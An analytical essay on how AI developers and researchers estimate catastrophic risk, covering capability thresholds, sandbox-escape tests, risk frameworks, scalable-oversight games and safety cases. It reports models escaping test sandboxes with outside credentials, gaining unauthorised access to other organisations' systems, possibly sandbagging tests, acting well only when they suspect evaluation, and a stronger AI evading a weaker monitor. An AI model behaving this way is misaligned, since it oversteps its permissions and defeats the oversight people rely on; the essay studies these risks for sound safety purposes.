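Developers mostly choose safeguards based on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not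 CB-2.

If a model is below a threshold, its developer can argue that it is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm (an inability argument). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists two alternatives for more capable models. The developer can argue that safeguards would prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (an alignment argument).

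An inability argument works like the dose calculation for the university's small reactor. If a model cannot help anyone make a new weapon, it does not matter how many people ask it to. Suppose a later model can help, and 1,000 people a year ask it to (an invented figure). Its developer installs a filter that stops 99% of them, so 10 get help. If each of those has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, there will be one attack per century on average. The developer now needs to know how many people ask, how often the filter fails and how often those who get help succeed.

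But a developer has to infer a model's capabilities from tests, whereas chlorine can be weighed. The model may do better later with better tools or instructions, and it may deliberately underperform on the tests. An inability argument is therefore weaker than a physical bound, and the developer needs to say how confident it is in the tests.

Tests also stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment, points out that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models could automate AI research. A perfect score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it cannot support a claim that the model is unable to do the work.

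The biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, left more room for an inability argument. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model for two research tasks, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. But 27 of the 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

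Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was still below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants the company to say what result would have put the model above it. Otherwise developers can report higher scores with every model and decide each time that the increase was not enough to cross the threshold.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the company's threshold for automated AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models similar enough to justify that conclusion. A capability measurement can settle such disputes only if the developer has said in advance how it will use the measurement.

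### From 3.1% to "low"

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.2 would break rules to finish a task. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to isolate the model. In most scenarios, the model could succeed only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations "low".

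To get from the percentage to the word, a reader has to accept four things:

1. The 3.1% is accurate.
2. The test shows something about how the model behaves in real use.
3. If the model misbehaves in real use, people or safeguards will usually stop it before it does catastrophic harm.
4. The remaining risk deserves the word "low".

Anthropic measured the first, and the rate corresponds to about 56 escapes. If the scenarios were independent, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. That estimate is precise enough for most purposes, but not to show that Mythos 5.2 escapes less often than Opus 5.5, which escaped in 3.3% of scenarios.

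Anthropic argues for the second but does not claim to be certain. Real tasks seldom require an escape, and real sandboxes should be stronger, so the rate in normal use could be much lower. But both versions of the model said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and studies of the model's inner workings.

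For the third, Anthropic had set out a detailed argument in August, mainly about the earlier Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. One is that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely".

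Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, how it trained these models, and direct tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion depends on how independent they are, as with two-legged arguments. All four could fail together if a model behaved well whenever anyone examined it, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

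The fourth step involves the most judgement. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the "low" rating but calls such ratings "a function of vibes", though he thinks Anthropic usually decides well. The same test result can be consistent with very different levels of risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model does a million tasks a year in which an escape would help, and escapes in 3.1% of them. If safeguards stop 99.9% of the escapes, 31 succeed. If each of those has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 in 32,000. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the yearly risk is about 1 in 320. Many people would call the first figure low and the second alarming.

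Comparing three versions of Mythos suggests that the test had limited influence on the rating:

| Model | Escapes in the sandbox test | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | "Low", from August |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | "Low", in September |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | "Low", in November |

The rate fell by a factor of more than 12, but the rating stayed at "low". The rating alone doesn't show whether "low" covers a very wide range of risks or whether Anthropic gave more weight to other evidence, such as the model's growing tendency to identify situations as possible tests. Giving such evidence more weight would be reasonable.

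Anthropic does change its rating in response to some evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

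The number of incidents does not give an obvious rate, because the rate depends on which transcripts are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth in transcripts it had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The first rate is about 2,500 times the second, mainly because Claude had little or no opportunity to do the same thing in so many of the transcripts in the wider search.

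Anthropic's September system card gives "increased uncertainty" as the reason for the change from "very low" to "low". The company may have thought a catastrophe more likely than before, or it may only have been less sure of its earlier estimate. The adjective doesn't show which, but a frequency with a range would, because the middle of the range would rise in the first case and the range would widen in the second.

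### How developers' frameworks score

Anthropic explains its reasoning in more detail than most developers. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk remains. Outsiders cannot see this tolerance or notice if the company relaxes it. Supporters of stating probabilities say the same about consequence arguments in other industries.

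The scores partly reflect the standard the assessors chose. They wanted companies to express tolerance as a probability and a severity, following a proposal some of them had helped to write, so a company that disagreed with this approach would do badly. They also scored what companies promised in writing, not what they did. Besides lacking numbers, the frameworks often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, even a qualitative one. A company could have done better by stating, for example, that it would not release a model if outside experts could get past its safeguards within a week.

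Companies could also improve by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, while methods of analysing AI risk may still need to be developed.

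### Why developers use words

Developers seldom explain their choice of words at length. Meta explained its own in its February 2025 framework by saying that the science of evaluating models was not yet robust enough to produce definitive quantitative measures of risk. Stelling and colleagues likewise think that discretionary wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty, although it limits what outsiders can check.

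A developer that announced a 1 in 3 million chance of catastrophe would be claiming knowledge that nobody has, and readers might trust the number more than they would trust "low". This is a good reason not to publish a single precise figure, but a weaker reason to give no figure at all. The EU Code already accepts ranges, so a developer could write that the yearly chance was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and explain what would narrow the range. A regulator would then know that the developer could not rule out a risk of 1 in 100, which might not be clear if the developer had written only "low".

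Describing risk in words rather than numbers also protects developers legally. New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer first breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. California also penalises developers that break their frameworks. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, an investigator who finds an internal estimate of 1 in 1,000 has a strong case. A company that commits only to "acceptable" risk can argue that it met that standard. A legislature that wants numbers will probably have to require them from every developer, because a developer that volunteers them takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid.

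## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

A legislature that wanted numbers from every AI developer would have to decide which numbers to require, and developers would need a way to produce them. A few researchers have proposed limits on the probability of catastrophe, and others have begun to build methods for estimating it. These methods give rough estimates for harms that are already common, such as ransomware attacks. The only estimates for human extinction are informed opinions, which differ by a factor of more than 100.

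### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI developers should have to show that their systems have no more than about a 1 in 100 million chance per year of causing human extinction. Nuclear regulators expect a reactor's owner to show that a meltdown is very unlikely, and Russell argues that the limit for extinction should be far stricter because extinction would be so much worse.

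This limit would add 1 in 100 million to each person's yearly risk of death, a hundredth of the level that ONR treats as broadly acceptable. But with 8 billion people at risk, it allows 80 expected deaths a year, which is surprisingly lenient for humanity as a whole. ONR's level for accidents that kill 100 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. If that level became ten times stricter with every tenfold increase in deaths, an accident that killed everybody would have to be rarer than 1 in 8 trillion a year. Nobody meant ONR's figures to apply to accidents that large, but Russell could have derived a much lower limit from nuclear practice than he did.

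A developer could not use past experience to show that a system meets Russell's limit. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 300 million years without an extinction, and our species is about 300,000 years old. The developer would instead need a theoretical argument like those for particle colliders, and would have to include the chance that the argument is mistaken. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the chance of extinction given a mistake would have to be below 1 in 100,000. A model too weak to threaten anyone might pass. For much more capable systems, the limit would probably amount to a ban until somebody found a better argument. A supporter of the limit can accept this result, as the NRC did for reactors whose risks nobody understands.

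### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on AI companies in 2025 to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, who reportedly accepted a risk of igniting the atmosphere. Tegmark estimated the constant at about 90%.

Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) published the supporting work in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker AI that keeps watch and a stronger one that tries to get away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A player *d* points weaker than its opponent wins with probability

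1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a player 400 points weaker wins 1 time in 11. But a model's skill at overseeing need not rise in step with its general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore had language models of different strengths play four games: a debate, a party game about hidden traitors called Mafia, a search for malicious code in a program, and a war game. They then worked out how skill at each game depended on general ability.

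They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. More stages make each gap smaller but add chances to fail. Suppose overseeing is easier than evading, which gives the overseer a 400-point advantage (an invented figure). Against a system 400 points stronger, a single stage succeeds half the time. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four stages of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

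Staged oversight of a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer succeeded 52% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10% in the search for malicious code and 9% in the war game. Tegmark's 90% estimate is close to the failure rates in the last two.

To read 90% as the probability of losing control, one has to assume that real oversight resembles the harder games and that the gap will be about 400 points. One also has to assume that the system will try to escape, that no other safeguard will stop it and that nobody can recover afterwards. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the system tries to escape, and that other safeguards would catch it half the time (both figures are invented). The probability is then

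0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 13.5%

The 90% is therefore better evidence of how often one kind of defence would fail against a determined opponent than of how likely a catastrophe is. Developers could still use the method to study how much safer a smaller gap would make them. Even 13.5% would be too high for anyone who accepts Russell's limit.

### Using a risk limit to choose the tests

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies set limits on risk. Such a limit might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider these risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to choose their capability thresholds,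 and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

Suppose a company will accept at most one extra successful attack of a certain kind per 1,000 years. It estimates that 20 groups a year would try such an attack with the model's help, and that each would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without it. Without the model, those groups would succeed about once every 5,000 years. A sixfold increase in their chance of success would add one successful attack per 1,000 years, so the company looks for tests that would reveal an increase of that size. If the estimate of 20 groups is wrong, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place, but outsiders can see why the company put it there.

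Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and that the thresholds should arguably play a more direct role if estimates become more reliable. For now, probabilities would have less influence on decisions under their proposal than under the NRC's limits on plant changes.

### From test scores to expected damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to produce the estimates. The method comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that scored developers' safety frameworks, and has six steps:

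1. Choose scenarios by combining kinds of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, the categories they suggest give 560 combinations, so analysts have to select a few that represent the rest.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who have little or no help from AI.
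4. Choose a measure of what AI models can do, usually a benchmark whose tasks range from easy to hard.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by computer simulation, as in a PRA.

In the fifth step, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers privately.

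*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one scenario, criminal gangs of about ten people break into companies with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, steal their data, encrypt what is left and demand a ransom.

They estimated that there are about 200 gangs of this size. They assumed that 40% attack companies in this range, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through flaws in software exposed to the internet. That leaves about 10 gangs. An attack has to get through a series of steps, such as running malicious code and moving between computers, each with an estimated chance of success between 50% and 90%. Multiplying these gives 6.4%. With 200 attempts per gang and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the yearly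 damage without AI is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Murray and colleagues checked this against other evidence. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much on average as the members of these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. But they also found evidence that each criminal carries out three or four successful attacks a year. That would mean about 35 per gang instead of the 13 in the calculation, raising the estimated damage to about $280 million. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, even before accounting for AI.

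For attackers with the best AI of late 2025, most of the answers came from a language model playing five cybersecurity experts. The combined estimate had a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. Its most likely value was $103 million. The closeness of this value to the earlier figure of $102 million does not show that AI made no difference, because the earlier figure is a simple product of best guesses and the later one comes from a simulation. Nine human experts who studied the same scenario expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did.

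In two of the nine scenarios, the calculated expected damage was lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the high values that had raised the average. An analyst who looked only at the totals might have mistaken the effect of narrower ranges for a reduction in risk.

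Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think the main benefit is showing experts where they disagree. The experts in their study disagreed, for example, about whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. In a small test of the baseline estimates, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

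The method also tends to miss some of the risk. Murray and colleagues say that it probably understates rare, very large losses and doesn't give a total across all scenarios. It also ignores that more gangs will probably attack when attacks succeed more often. Suppose there is an equal chance that 5 gangs attack once each with a 3% success rate or that 15 gangs attack once each with a 9% success rate. The average is 0.75 successes, but multiplying the average number of gangs by the average success rate gives only 0.6.

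A bigger danger is that tests understate what models can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because a model deliberately did badly. The estimates for every scenario would then be too optimistic at once, like a common-cause failure in a reactor. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh all the other uncertainties if they included it in the calculation.

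### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Murray's team mostly modelled attacks that resemble past ones. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more concerned about catastrophes that nobody has imagined, because an analyst cannot assign them a probability. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process regularly.

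In the simplest version of their mathematics, catastrophes occur at random with a constant average rate, and each does a random amount of damage. The expected yearly loss is then the rate multiplied by the average damage. Suppose that the writers produce three scenarios (with invented figures):

| Scenario | Frequency | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's systems fail for a week | Once in 50 years | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
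| A power grid fails for a month | Once in 500 years | $200 billion | $0.4 billion |
| An epidemic follows a laboratory attack | Once in 5,000 years | $5 trillion | $1 billion |

If only the first had ever happened, an analyst who relied on the record would miss seven-eighths of the expected loss. But most of the expected loss comes from the epidemic, whose frequency is the hardest to estimate.

Carpenter and colleagues cite as a precedent a federal programme under which American insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers have to estimate property damage, business interruption and the cost of injured workers' claims. For this scenario, they are not instructed to estimate how likely the attack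 is. The precedent therefore shows that insurers can price consequences, which is the easier half of the proposal.

Vivid detail can also distort judgements of likelihood. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone. Underwriters could guard against this error by estimating the chance of a general event, such as any epidemic with an artificial cause, before they read a particular story about one.

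### Confidence in an inability argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case's conclusion. They used a published template for an inability argument, which concludes that releasing a model would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They examined one small part of it, the claim that the developer would take the model offline within seven days if someone used it for a new kind of attack. The developer would need to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and shut the model down within one more.

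This part of the argument has seven components, all of which have to hold. If they are independent, multiplying the confidence in each gives the confidence in the whole. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, which gives a lower bound even if the components are related. Barrett and colleagues illustrated both methods with invented inputs. In one example, the confidence levels for six of the components were 60%, 80%, 90%, 90%, 80% and 70%. The doubts about these alone add up to 130%, so the cautious method gives a confidence of zero for the whole claim, while multiplication gives about 20%.

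To be 95% confident in the claim, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in every component. If a full safety case had 100 components, the reader would need to be about 99.95% confident in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence, especially for predictions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. More thorough arguments also score lower under this method, because each added component reduces the total confidence unless it is certain. Developers could avoid some of this by using two-legged arguments.

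Barrett and colleagues had better results with their method for getting probabilities for individual doubts. They had a language model play 50 experts, who answered in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the previous answers each time. They tested this on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the website's users, meaning that events it rated 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Calibration is only part of accuracy, however. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

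The panel estimated a 67% chance that commercial pressure would discourage developers from shutting a model down, and a 69% chance that serious attacks would go undisclosed. When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the answers typically varied by only about 5 percentage points. But the same language model produced the answers each time, so this consistency doesn't show that other estimators would agree. A team in the European ammonia project would also have looked consistent if it had repeated its own analysis ten times.

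Barrett and colleagues conclude that putting a credible number on confidence is hard, but that trying to do so improves a safety case because it shows which doubts matter most. They also note that a developer can defend a weaker claim with more confidence. Instead of claiming that a model poses no risk of cyberattacks, it could claim that the yearly chance of more than $1 billion of damage is below 1%. The claim then includes the event's probability, and evidence can count for or against it.

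### How good the inputs are

All these methods need measurements of how much AI helps people or how models behave, and even careful experiments can leave a wide range of plausible values. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. They worked in a real laboratory, some with access to the AI models of mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

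The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not detect a moderate effect. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. In a calculation like Murray's, that range alone would add a factor of 13 to the uncertainty. Participants with AI did somewhat better on several individual tasks, such as growing cells. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models of December 2026, which are much more capable, or about people who already have some training.

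A model may also suspect that its intentions are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good results weaker evidence, as in Anthropic's sandbox test.

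An invented example shows how much weaker. Suppose that a well-intentioned model always passes a certain test, and that a badly intentioned one passes 10% of the time if it does not suspect a test and always if it does. The table shows how suspicious an assessor should be after the model passes:

| Suspicion before the test | After a pass, if the model never suspects a test | After a pass, if it suspects one 96% of the time |
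|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 49% |

In the last column, the assessor has learned almost nothing from the test. Researchers can study the remaining 4% of cases separately, although a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. They can also compare how often the model suspects a test during tests and during ordinary use. If the rates are the same, the model has less opportunity to behave well only when it is being tested.

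The table also illustrates an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who argues that estimates of this kind of risk depend heavily on the assessor's prior beliefs. Two assessors who start at 1% and 50% can see the same results and still disagree by a factor of about 50. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Greenblatt would rather have developers focus on collecting evidence than on arguing a safety case. A developer could partly meet his objection by reporting how many times more likely its results would be from a safe model than from a dangerous one. Readers could then use this ratio to update their own prior beliefs. But the developer would have to estimate how a dangerous model behaves in tests, which is also uncertain.

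### Whether the estimates are worth making

Holden Karnofsky objects that a rigorous assessment of AI risks would take too long. He prefers "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance to stop or add safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. His concern is realistic. Rasmussen's team needed three years to assess two reactors. Murray and colleagues report that assessing a single AI scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who are hard to find, and developers release new models every few months.

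Analysts can save time by reusing their work. Once experts have estimated how each benchmark score would change the risk, analysts only need to score each new model, until models solve the whole benchmark. A developer can also make a rough estimate in days if it gives an honest range. And if a model could cause a catastrophe, the time needed to assess it may be a reason to delay its release. Karnofsky's objection is therefore strongest when decisions must wait for a full analysis and nobody can stop releases in the meantime.

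Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made a more fundamental objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, calculating from a well-tested theory, or relying on personal judgement. No similar event has happened, and nobody has a well-tested theory of how advanced AI will affect humanity. That leaves personal judgement, and a government that relied on it would be restricting people's freedom on the basis of a guess. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is not much help either, because someone who always says 1% when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 will hardly ever see enough events to reveal the mistake.

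The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) shows how widely such judgements can differ. The institute brought together 22 experts and skilled forecasters, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups remained far apart after discussing their reasons at length.

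Both groups' figures exceed Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 20% is about 1 in 340 a year, and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 63,000, still about 1,600 times the limit. If the figures were reliable, a government that accepted the limit would not need to decide which group was right. But people may say "0.1%" simply to mean "very unlikely". The institute has also found that members of the public give far lower probabilities of extinction when the question offers odds such as 1 in a million alongside examples of rare events. Answers that depend so much on wording are a poor basis for judging whether a risk meets such a low limit. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to object to treating these figures as measurements. Their objection does not show that the risk is small, and it applies equally to a developer who calls the risk "low" without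 saying why.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite". A risk assessor who multiplied probability by severity would get an infinite risk for every such model and could not tell which was safer. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as AI.

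Feakins and colleagues suggest relying on the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but infinite severity is a problem there too, because the cost of a safeguard could never be grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. It is simpler not to multiply probability by severity. A regulator can limit the probability of extinction directly, as Russell proposes, and prefer a model with half the probability without putting a value on humanity. Feakins and colleagues still want developers to assess risks. Their main complaint is that AI developers tend to test a finished model and then argue that it is safe to release, whereas engineers in other industries reduce hazards from the start of the design. If a developer waits until the final tests to estimate the risk, the cheapest ways to reduce it may no longer be available.

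### Which AI harms analysts can estimate now

Analysts can estimate the damage from common crimes such as ransomware and fraud, though perhaps only to within a factor of 100 or more. These crimes happen often enough that police, insurers and security companies keep records of them, so a bad estimate should eventually become obvious. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers will have to explain why. It will be harder to tell how much of any change in damage comes from AI, because attackers, defenders and AI models are all changing at once.

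Developers can also estimate how often their models break rules in ordinary use, because they have records of millions of sessions. They have to choose the sessions carefully, since Anthropic got two very different rates for the same kind of incident from different sets of sessions. Developers also cannot tell from the rate of minor incidents how many would lead to a catastrophe.

Analysts can estimate some of the quantities that determine the risk of an attack with a known disease, but not the overall risk. Experiments can measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work, but nobody knows how many people would try to carry out an attack if they had that help. If no biological attack has killed 100 people in the past 25 years, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that such attacks occurred at a rate below about one every 8 years. That limit comes from a period when few would-be attackers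 had capable AI. It also does not cover a new disease that could spread around the world, and the harm from such a disease has no useful upper limit. Analysts can still compare safeguards. A filter that lets through a tenth as many dangerous answers as another is probably the better choice however many attackers there are.

Nobody can currently estimate the probability of loss of control or extinction reliably enough to decide by that estimate whether a model is safe enough. Murray and colleagues believe their method could extend to loss of control, but they have not tested it there in depth, and there is no history of similar events without AI to start from. Researchers can measure parts of the problem, for example by training a model to misbehave and counting how often the developer's monitors catch it. But they cannot yet measure how often the same monitors would catch a more capable model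 that nobody knew was misbehaving.
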